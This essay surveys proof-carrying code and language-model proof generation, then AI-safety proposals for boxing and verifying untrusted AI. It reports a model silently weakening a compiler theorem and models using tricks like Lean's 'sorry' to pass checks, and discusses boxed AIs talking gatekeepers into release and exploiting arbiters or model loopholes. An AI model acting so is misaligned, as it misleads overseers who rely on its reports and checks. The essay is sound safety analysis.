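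The better arrangement depends largely on how much work the producer must do to supply a proof. When a proof took months of expert work, few authors could have supplied one for anything beyond type safety. Language models have greatly reduced that work, mostly within the last year.

### Models that write programs and proofs

A language model writes proofs much as it writes code, and it often gets them wrong. When the checker rejects a proof, the model can use the error message to try again. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of tool. In the *proof assistants* Lean and Rocq, the author writes a proof and a small checker verifies it. In Dafny and Verus, the author adds invariants and hints to the program, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof.

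In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define *vericoding* as generating formally verified code from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications and tested models on a usable subset. The models had to write both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts and the error messages from each failure. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference.

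The headline rates appear to count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The gap between this pooled rate and a single model's score can be sizeable. On DafnyBench, an older set of tasks in which the model only has to restore missing hints and invariants, Bursuc and colleagues report 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best single model's score as about 89%. Pooling is still fair from the consumer's point of view, because a consumer with a sound checker can ask nine models and use whichever proof passes, losing only the time spent on the failed attempts.

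Difficulty varied widely even within one language. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that, in the original Lean results, nine models together solved 12.9% of 62 tasks on the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography and 44.2% of 172 tasks mostly about memory safety and correct results. Comparisons between languages are also unreliable when each language has a different mix of tasks. *AlgoVeri* avoids this problem by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, well below the rates on the easier collections.

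### All 1,325 theorems

These figures are already out of date. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, has about a thousand competition problems in the programming language Rust, each with a Verus specification. In its makers' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description on the first attempt in 92% of cases, but when given the specification and the code, it produced an acceptable proof in only 14%. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems.

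Their system translates each program and its specification into Lean and turns the specification into one or more theorems, 1,325 in all. An agent, here the model Claude Opus 5.5 running software tools on its own, then tries to prove them one at a time. The agent may write the proof but not change the theorem or the translated program, and the system enforces this by comparing both byte for byte with the originals. The agent had three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem, and could test drafts in Lean any number of times between checks. Lean accepted 944 proofs at the first official check, and none took more than seven checks. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

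The agent also found the loop invariants, which the 1996 prover could not do. In one problem, the program must reverse the digits of a number. It keeps two numbers, the digits still to be moved and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). The agent's invariant was that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair gives the right answer. The agent never saw the benchmark's own proof, which contains nearly the same invariant. It finished its proof in about two minutes, using three official checks.

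The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the progress because the tests differed. GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus without feedback, while the agent used Lean, a newer model and many attempts. Serbanuta and colleagues were also reporting on their own company's product. However, when they ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's Verus protocol on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on one. This suggests that the improvement came more from the model than from the switch to Lean.

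It is also not confined to one expensive model. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. The cheapest of those successful settings cost about 50 cents per theorem. The sample is small, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

Some of the translated specifications may be wrong, and a proof that a program meets a mistranslated specification doesn't show that it meets the original. Benchmark tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. For most of the others, an AI agent compared the translation with the original and found no errors, though for 178 of them it examined only a sample of 40. The results also may not carry over to most software, which has none of the advantages of competition problems: they are short, self-contained and come with specifications that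 experts have reviewed.

### Proofs about working software

Cryptographic code is a harder case. Klaus and colleagues applied a similar pipeline to Rust code used in cryptographic proof systems. People wrote the specifications. Their main example is a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. They stated six theorems about it, including that the result never exceeds a configured maximum. An AI prover called Aleph proved two in February 2026, and the other four were still unproved when the paper appeared in May.

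Aleph did well on routine reasoning about branches and simple arithmetic. People still had to choose the specifications, find the loop invariants and identify the algebraic facts linking the code to the mathematics. Klaus and colleagues concluded that the provers saved labour but did not fundamentally change the work. They expected the division of work between people and provers to shift. The October result suggests that it already has for loop invariants, at least in short programs, but nobody has shown the same for the algebraic facts.

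Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, took on a longer proof. CertiCoq is a compiler whose developers are proving it correct piece by piece. One of its stages names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". The goal was to prove that this rewriting never changes the result of a program that finishes. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage, and an earlier attempt at this one was abandoned after about 1,200 lines.

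Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, first tried to complete the abandoned proof but kept repeating itself without making progress. Paraskevopoulou then told it to start again with the experts' finished proof as a template. In about 96 hours it produced a Rocq proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 in the template. The model often worked unattended for hours. Paraskevopoulou decided the order of work, explained how the two stages corresponded and pointed out that the first version of the main theorem was too weak to build on. Near the end, she also repaired two commands by hand in a part that should have been easy. She did not record her hours, so the saving in human labour is unknown, though it must have been large.

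At one point the model changed the theorem. The experts' method for programs that never finish counts steps, and requires the compiled program to take at least as many as the original. The rewriting can shorten a program, in one case from three steps to two, so the requirement did not hold. The model removed the requirement from the theorem, proved the rest and did not mention the change. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the missing part. The model did write out a counterexample explaining the obstacle. The final result covers only programs that finish.

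In Paraskevopoulou's project, the model wrote both the statement and the proof, so somebody had to read the statement. The 1996 scheme avoids this problem because the kernel computes the formula to be proved. Serbanuta and colleagues get the same protection by locking the theorem.

### When the producer also writes the specification

A language model can write the specifications and programs as well as the proofs. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the requirements for an interpreter that carries out the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. Within 30 minutes and without human help, the agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq containing specifications, programs and proofs. A translator then turned the programs into C++. The same system using Dafny instead of Rocq did not finish in that time. Fang and Xiong attribute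 the difference to feedback after a failed proof attempt, because Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved, while Dafny's solver often ran out of time. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one run with each language.

The proofs show that the interpreter meets the agent's own specifications. For one jump instruction, these include that the destination address is always even and that the instruction does not change memory. The specifications could still omit or misstate something in the processor manual. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests, but a language model wrote those too, so the same misreading of the manual could appear in the specifications, the program and the tests. Random testing with 98 million inputs found no crashes or hangs, but it would not have detected a wrong answer.

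In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on the specification. They built a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects. In one, a plotting library drew histograms that ran off the edge of the chart. The specification for the fix requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would pass.

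They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues, with different kinds of help. An issue counts as resolved if the model's change passes the project's hidden tests. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| nothing | 85.0% |
| a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| the places to edit | 88.2% |
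| a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

With a correct specification, the model could also do the proving. In 93.6% to 95.0% of cases, it resolved the issue and produced a verified implementation that reviewers judged equivalent to its code change. The verified implementation represents the new code in the verifier's language and relies on assumptions about the functions it calls, so the guarantee for the Python code itself is weaker than in proof-carrying code.

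A specification the model wrote for itself gave it no measurable benefit. When the agent had to write one from the issue and the code alone, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the failed specifications described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix also had to change, so a program could satisfy the specification and still contain the bug. The auditors were also language models, and Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence rather than proof. But the verdicts fit the other results, since specifications from unresolved issues failed 92% of the time and those from resolved issues failed about half the time.

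Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, found something similar in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on ten small Python programs. Programs with loops took more attempts, the model never verified a sorting routine, and when a requirement was hard to prove, it fell back on the simplest specification available. Ten programs are weak evidence by themselves, but a producer that writes its own specification can always weaken it to make the proof easier.

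### Unreliable producers and strategic ones

Proof-carrying code is best at handling producers that are honest but unreliable. In Serbanuta and colleagues' run, 381 theorems needed more than one official check, but the failed proofs did no damage because nobody relied on them. The same was true of Haiku 4.5's 43 failures. A model that produces one valid proof in twenty is slow and expensive, but its proofs are as trustworthy as any others once a sound checker accepts them.

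Without a proof, the consumer has to judge each output on its merits. Only some of the 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with formal proofs. For those, a reader can run the checker and then concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the text. For the others, someone has to read the argument line by line, because a model can produce a fluent argument that has a gap in it.

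Models have also tried to get around the check. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen answers for tricks such as Lean's placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, and they added tests as they caught models using new tricks. This is weak evidence of a strategic producer. A system under pressure to pass a check will find shortcuts even if it has no further goal, and neither the tricks nor the weakened compiler theorem gave the model any visible advantage beyond finishing the task. Paraskevopoulou caught the weakened theorem because her next step depended on the missing part, whereas a producer with a plan would have had reason to weaken something that no later step would test.

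The success rates don't show whether a producer is strategic, because a strategic one might score just as well. If its aim depended on people continuing to use its work, it would also prove all 1,325 theorems. The experiments record whether an output passed, and sometimes whether it was correct, but none was set up to test a strategic producer. Such a test would have to give the model an aim that conflicts with the consumer's, let it choose among several outputs that would all pass, and measure the effects of the chosen output when the consumer uses it.

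## How AI safety writers took up the arrangement

Writers on AI safety assumed a strategic producer long before language models could write useful proofs. They asked what people could safely accept from an AI that was far more intelligent than they were and might want to harm them. One answer, the same as Necula and Lee's, was to demand something a simple machine can check and use nothing that fails the check. Some of these writers credited proof-carrying code for the idea. Paul Christiano, who proposed a version in 2010, seems to have reached it without drawing on proof-carrying code.

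### One bit out of the box

Christiano (2010) posted *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* on LessWrong, a web forum whose members called an AI *friendly* if it would reliably act for the good of humanity. He described himself as a cryptographer, not an AI researcher. He imagined a self-improving AI called Hal that might destroy the world if anyone simply switched it on, but that was intelligent enough to design a friendly AI. He supposed, "optimistically", that researchers had defined a class of programs whose friendliness a machine could verify. The problem was to get such a program out of Hal without letting anything else out.

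His solution relies on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its results stay encrypted. Someone without the secret key can learn nothing about the program except its length.

1. The operators run Hal in encrypted form and give it whatever information about the world it needs.
2. After a set time, they destroy Hal and keep its encrypted output.
3. A test program, the *arbiter*, examines the output, still encrypted, to determine whether it is the code of a certifiably friendly AI.
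4. The operators decrypt a single bit, the arbiter's verdict.
5. If the verdict is no, they stop. If it is yes, they run the new AI, again in encrypted form, and decrypt only what it outputs.

Apart from the encryption, this is close to how Necula and Lee's kernel treats a packet filter. Hal is the code producer, the operators are the code consumer, and the definition of a friendly program is the safety policy. A kernel's owner can safely look at a filter that fails the check, but Christiano's operators never see a failed output because he wanted to avoid giving Hal any channel that a person would have to read.

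Some evidence suggests that reading an untrusted AI's messages is dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes role-playing experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on friendly AI. He played a boxed AI, and each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by keeping him in. In three of five attempts, he talked the gatekeeper into letting him out. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence about how people would guard a real AI, but a real AI could also be more intelligent than Yudkowsky.

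Christiano guessed that the encryption might make a program run a couple of billion times slower with the methods of 2010, though he hoped researchers could improve on this enormously. He has since written that he thinks the cryptography is fine but no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

Some readers doubted that one bit was the real limit. Hal sends the operators a single bit, but it can send the arbiter millions, and a message to the arbiter might exploit a bug and take it over. In response, Christiano proposed using only arbiters simple enough for people to prove correct. For example, an arbiter could accept a short program that correctly predicts some experimental data, which is much easier to test than friendliness.

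Another reader suggested using several arbiters. If two arbiters each have an exploitable flaw with probability 1/2, and the flaws are independent, Hal can fool both with probability only 1/4. A good objection was that nobody could know the flaws were independent. If both arbiters rely on the same mistaken definition of friendliness, a program that exploits the mistake fools both.

### A certificate from an enemy

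Christiano considered the friendliness test the weak point of his scheme, and Yudkowsky objected to the same part. The scheme is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and certify a mind it designed, but can't yet build a friendly AI themselves. Yudkowsky thought this combination very unlikely. Another reader compared the scheme to making space suits for horses, which nobody ever did because by the time people could reach the moon, they could also build electric rovers.

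Yudkowsky did want to use proofs, but for a different purpose. In his plan, well-meaning programmers start with a fairly simple AI, which then rewrites itself perhaps a billion times. Before each rewrite, the AI proves certain things about the change, so that the programmers' intentions survive it. These proofs can only preserve good intentions that are already there, so they would not work, he wrote, for "a finished AI that was handed you by a hostile superintelligence".

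The reply was that Yudkowsky underestimated what it means to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language in which they could describe friendliness and the superintelligence could find a proof, but they would not need a technique for proving friendliness. According to the reply, though, writing this description might be as hard as the original problem.

The reply is right about who has to find the proof. Necula and Lee's kernel did not need a method for proving a packet filter safe, and Serbanuta and colleagues had a language model prove their theorems. But in both cases people had written the specifications.

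Yudkowsky's claim about timing also depends on the premise that anyone able to define friendliness formally would be close to building a friendly AI. One reader challenged this by imagining a system of equations in which every solution is the source code of a friendly AI. People could test a proposed solution by putting it into the equations, even if they could never find one themselves. The example shows that the situation Yudkowsky dismissed is possible, but not that it is likely or would last long.

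Better theorem provers strengthen both sides' arguments. They make it more plausible that an AI could supply the proof, and also that people who had the equations could solve them with ordinary tools and would never need to run Hal.

Christiano also argued that any theory of friendliness would provide some way to certify programs. Another reader explained that even Yudkowsky's plan would do so. To certify a new program, Hal would supply a sequence Y of changes leading to it from a known friendly program X, and the arbiter would check that each change preserves friendliness.

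This answers the complaint that preservation proofs cannot apply to a finished program. But the rules for permitted changes now have to withstand an enemy. If only one change in a trillion would exploit a loophole in them, well-meaning programmers will probably never come across it, but Hal will search for it. A later comment in the discussion likewise argues that the test must never accept an unfriendly program, because a superhuman intelligence is looking for cases where it does. Wrongly rejecting a friendly program would only waste a run.

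Someone suggested to Yudkowsky that checking a proof of friendliness must be easier than producing one. He replied that this was false and, when asked why, said only that the reasons were too long to write out. His denial is hard to defend as a claim about formal proofs. It is more plausible if "checking" includes making sure that the proved statement amounts to friendliness.

The reply also assumes that Hal will cooperate. Someone who writes a packet filter has a reason to attach a proof because they want the kernel to run the filter, but Hal might prefer to output nothing.

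### Borrowed or reinvented

Neither Christiano's post nor the discussion beneath it mentions proof-carrying code, Necula or Lee. Christiano presents his scheme as an application of cryptography, and he takes homomorphic encryption from work on *private delegated computation*, in which someone hands a calculation to a stranger's computer without revealing the data. He may still have known of proof-carrying code, since it was fourteen years old by 2010 and a computer scientist could easily have heard of it. But he more likely arrived at the idea independently, because the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one was enough to suggest it.

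Demanding a proof was not the obvious approach for people thinking about boxing at the time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which builds on a 2011 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, suggests sealing the AI in a metal cage and limiting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". It also recommends asking questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of the answers, picked at random after the AI has replied so that it can't know which ones will be checked.

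Random checks show how often an AI lies, but a strategic AI might need to lie only once. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a thousand random checks have only about a 10% chance of catching a lie. A sound proof checker examines every answer, though only for the property in the specification.

Later interest in Christiano's proposal has focused at least partly on the encryption. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, whose author began working towards such a box in 2023, credits Christiano but treats extracting a friendly AI as just one possible use of the box.

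Other writers borrowed openly from proof-carrying code. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, by a former doctoral student of Necula's, proposes that AI agents trade skills as code with proofs attached. The essay uses a real attack to show why signatures would not be enough. A new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and hid a vulnerability in it that became active only in certain circumstances related to bitcoin. A signature would still have correctly confirmed that the package came from its maintainer.

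The essay treats trade between agents separately from the case of a single AI that checks its own revisions against its original requirements. Yudkowsky's plan resembles the single-AI case, and his objection to Christiano is largely that proofs designed for that case do not carry over to code from an enemy. Proof-carrying code was designed for code from strangers, but it needs a policy that the consumer can state in full. Necula and Lee could write such a policy for memory safety, but nobody has written one for friendliness.

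### Proofs for chips, laboratories and drones

The most ambitious explicit borrowing of proof-carrying code is in *Provably safe systems*, a 2023 manifesto by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who call it a fundamental component of their approach. They credit the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis and cite his 1999 article, but not his earlier paper with Lee. They argue that the scheme is now practical far beyond its original uses because machine learning can find proofs that are too complex for people to find.

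They aim to control *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and any more powerful AI that follows. They define several kinds of system.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | hardware, software, a social system or a combination that provably meets a formal specification |
| Proof-carrying code | software that carries a proof that running it will meet a specification |
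| Provable contract | a rule that secure hardware checks before a physical action takes place |
| Provably compliant hardware | hardware that operates only as a provable contract allows |
| Provable meta-contract | a rule about creating or changing provable contracts, such as a voting procedure |

They explain how the layers would work together with the example of terrorists who use an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Chip factories would sell processors only with built-in checks, and the processors would run only certified programs. Without a proof that the virus was safe for people, the design program would not output it, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not take off, so the terrorists would have to get past every layer.

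In the plan, AI first discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, then turns them into proof-carrying code. Finally, a worldwide standard requires powerful hardware to run only such code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the resulting programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

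In Necula and Lee's arrangement, the consumer owns the kernel and wants the check because it protects his own machine. In the manifesto, the law would require hardware makers to build the check in, and the check might be meant to stop the hardware's owner. The system therefore has to protect its checkers from their owners, for example with sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys. Necula and Lee did not have this problem, since a consumer who switched off the checker would mainly endanger himself.

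### Using an AI without trusting it

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a checker can validate a proof regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote it. Omohundro has also said that people could require untrusted AIs to supply proofs with their designs and software, and then use the results without worrying about the properties of the AIs themselves.

He is right about any property the specification covers, but the producer's aims can still affect everything it leaves open. Christiano noted in 2010 that when a problem has several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them, and he addressed this in a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*

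The claim is also hard to reconcile with the manifesto's plan for writing specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this task, with an AGI helping them make sure that nothing is missing. No proof checker can determine whether the AGI's advice about what to specify is complete. People must therefore either take advice from an AGI they don't trust, in which case its properties matter again, or rely on one they do trust, in which case the scheme needs a trustworthy AI.

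Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans" and suggest starting with easier goals. One example, which they call quite easy to formalise, is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. However, a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so software could satisfy this specification and still let him read the owner's files. Even this goal is therefore narrower than what the owner means by security, but a proof would still be useful because it would rule out break-ins through programming errors.

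### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Its main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. From this theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

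For a single machine with an exact description and a precise rule, this conclusion is correct and doesn't need Gödel's theorem. In principle, someone could list every state the machine can reach and look for a forbidden one. If no forbidden state appears, the list is a proof of safety.

A proof that lists every possible state would be too long to write out, since one kilobyte of memory alone can be in 2<sup>8192</sup> states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>. In practice, people will know only that nobody has found a shorter proof, and the system may still be safe, like some of the programs that Necula and Lee's kernel rejects. Harm to people also depends on what happens outside the computer, so the proof would need to include a description of the outside world.

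The argument is therefore a reason for people not to rely on their own failure to find flaws when an enemy is searching for them. It does not show that every system without a known proof has a flaw.

### The claim that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claim that computability theory makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence, which threatens the whole approach. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people and "allows it otherwise".

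Their proof has the same structure as the argument that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. They assume that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a program R will harm people when it runs on input D. Harm would then have to judge a program that first runs any chosen program T and then harms people. That program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, so Harm would have to determine whether T ever finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so Harm cannot exist, and neither can a control strategy that depends on it.

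The reasoning about Harm is sound, but the conclusion about containment holds only if the control strategy must allow every harmless program. A strategy that blocks every program prevents all harm from running them and requires no calculation. It is useless, but it shows that preventing harm is computable when nothing else is required.

Proof-carrying code drops the same requirement without blocking everything. If T is a loop that plainly never ends, the producer can prove that the program never reaches the harmful action, and the consumer accepts it. If nobody can predict whether T ends, the consumer refuses the program, so Turing's result does not rule out this method.

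Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that predicting harm requires simulating the program, but a proof checker doesn't run the program it checks. Necula and Lee's kernel, for example, checks a proof that a packet filter is safe for every possible packet before running it on any.

They consider formal verification but dismiss it because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence, in their account, is written in a general-purpose language and takes the state of the world as input. This is a serious objection to verifying the superintelligence itself. In Christiano's scheme, however, the arbiter verifies only what Hal produces, which can be a program simple enough to prove safe even if Hal is too complicated for anyone to analyse.

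Hal does have to run before it can submit anything, and during that time only the box protects people. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation in their own proof, where they assume that running T harms nobody.

To illustrate the difficulty in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a proof checked in Rocq. A problem that is undecidable in general can still have provable answers in particular cases, and a code consumer needs an answer only for the program it has received.

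Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible. Proof-carrying code does not depend on which view is right.

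Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is *aligned*, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. They propose building AIs only from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. This resembles the certificate from the 2010 discussion, in which every permitted change to a friendly program keeps it friendly. They would also require the AI to always finish its calculation, which the packet-filter policy ensured by forbidding backward jumps. Someone must still define the standard, which they treat as a separate problem.

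Alfonseca and colleagues' better argument is that people want superintelligent machines for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which are beyond the limits of existing verification methods. Refusing unproved outputs would protect people from bad answers to these problems, but if nobody can state formally what a safe answer is, people would have to refuse the good answers too.

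## Applying the arrangement to outputs that are not programs

Most of what people hope to get from a very capable AI, such as treatments, engineering designs, plans and advice, is not software. Before they can demand a proof with any of these, they need a replacement for each part of Necula and Lee's scheme.

| Part of the 1996 scheme | Its role for a packet filter | What replaces it for an answer, plan or design |
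|---|---|---|
| Machine code | tells the processor what to do | the output, in a form exact enough for a formula to refer to |
| Abstract machine | gives the next state after each instruction | a model of what happens when somebody acts on the output |
| Precondition | describes the situation in which the kernel calls the filter | facts about the world at the start, such as a patient's weight |
| Rules of the safety policy | limit which memory the filter may use | a specification of acceptable results, in the terms of the model |
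| Verification condition | follows from the code and the policy | follows from the output, the specification and the model |
| Proof and checker | show that the condition holds | the same, or a proof that the risk of a violation stays below a limit |
| Execution | the kernel runs the filter | somebody takes the drug, builds the bridge or makes the payment |

The proof and the checker are the easiest parts to carry over, because a checker works the same way whether the symbols stand for memory addresses or milligrams. The output is harder, because a paragraph of advice lacks the exact meaning of machine code, and someone has to restate it in a formal language before anyone can prove anything about it. The abstract machine is the hardest part to replace.

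### A patient has no manual

Necula and Lee could give an exact description of the Alpha processor because engineers had designed it to follow a written specification. A chip that behaves differently from the specification is faulty. Nobody built the human body, the weather or the housing market to a specification, so any model of them is a summary of what people have observed so far.

Suppose an AI recommends a course of some drug. In the model of the drug, each dose raises the concentration in the patient's blood by 10 units, and the body removes half of the drug before the next dose. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds 20. The proof needs one invariant, like a loop invariant in a program. The invariant is that the concentration is at most 20 just after each dose. The first dose brings it to 10. If it is at most 20 after one dose, it falls to at most 10 before the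 next, which raises it to at most 20 again. The invariant therefore holds throughout, and a checker would accept the proof.

If this patient's kidneys are weak and remove only a quarter of the drug between doses, the same course pushes the concentration towards 40, twice the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the patient loses half the drug between doses.

People can avoid the problem by requiring only that the dose match the one printed on the drug's label for a patient of this weight. Checking this relation between the input and the output requires no model of the body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such relations with those between an input and its *outcome*, which are often what people care about but require a model of the world to check.

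### World model, specification and verifier

Skalse and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. Anyone can audit the guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

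The verifier can examine either the AI itself or only its output. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) points out that validating only the output is a form of boxing, which does not change the AI's aims.

Skalse and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models run from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator trained on data is level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models with a proof that they correctly summarise the laws of physics are level 4. Specifications run from 0 to 7, and the top level would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers run from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

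They handle human behaviour ingeniously. An accurate model of a person would amount to an artificial general intelligence, so they suggest listing a set of things the person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This is safe if the set is wide enough, but then little can be proved. For example, if the set includes a patient swallowing the whole bottle at once, hardly any prescription can be proved safe.

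They also propose a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. This is one reason to approve an AI's plans for short periods and to monitor whether events still match the model, as they recommend.

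The calculation is reasonable for an honest producer, but ε is hard to estimate for a strategic one. People would normally estimate it from situations they have already seen, and a producer that knows where the model is wrong can propose a plan that leads there. A model that fails in one situation in a million may then fail on the first plan, just as Hal would find the one loophole in a trillion.

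Some critics think the world is too complex for an adequate model to exist. Skalse and colleagues reply that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models must then be possible. But this shows at most that the AI would have such a model, perhaps in a form that nobody could read or check. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

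The prospects vary greatly across their eight examples. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the two programs are equivalent and the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the inputs and what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, and the world model is a model of the human body. A checker could almost use the first specification, but the second mostly restates what a patient hopes for. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they discuss chatbots. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

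### Safeguarded AI turns to software

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA, is one attempt to build the three components. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy with mathematical guarantees of safety. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets the AI's outputs through once they have been verified.

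ARIA has since changed the plan. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. He stopped the selection of teams shortly before applications closed, and the money went to software tools for modelling and verification. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, partly because it could no longer assume that the public would not get access to dangerous AI, and a gatekeeper does little good if people can use the same AI without one.

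Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the new plan in May 2026 in a document also called *Safeguarded AI*. It describes international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. In a funding call that closed in July, the programme asked what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that people can now verify, and invited other teams to attack the results. The programme still lists energy grids, medical devices and supply chains as later targets, but it ends in 2027.

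ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not claim that modelling the physical world has proved too hard, so the change is only weak evidence against world models. But it means the programme will first demonstrate its methods on software, which requires the fewest changes to the 1996 scheme.

### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, still require a proof but do almost entirely without a world model. In their scheme, *proof-carrying output*, an AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof of *φ-compliance*.

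- x is the input, consisting of signed documents and multiple-choice selections.
- y is the AI's output.
- φ is a rule that a named authority has published, and it must be decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether a given pair satisfies it.
- The pair (x, y) is φ-compliant if and only if φ(x, y) = 1.

As an example, suppose a simple tax rule is written so that φ(x, y) = 1 when y is 20% of the amount by which the income in x exceeds £12,000. With a signed income statement of £40,000, only the answer £5,600 is compliant. It is still compliant if the taxpayer left a second income out of the statement.

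Tax computation is the first of three case studies that Avni and colleagues implemented. The second checks whether autonomous vehicles comply with their rules, using *signal temporal logic*, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. A rule might be that whenever the gap to the car in front falls below 20 metres, the speed drops below 10 metres per second within two seconds. The signals must have a finite length, so a checker can examine them from beginning to end. If the signals come from a planned journey, the proof covers the plan but not whether the car keeps to it, which depends on the brakes and the road.

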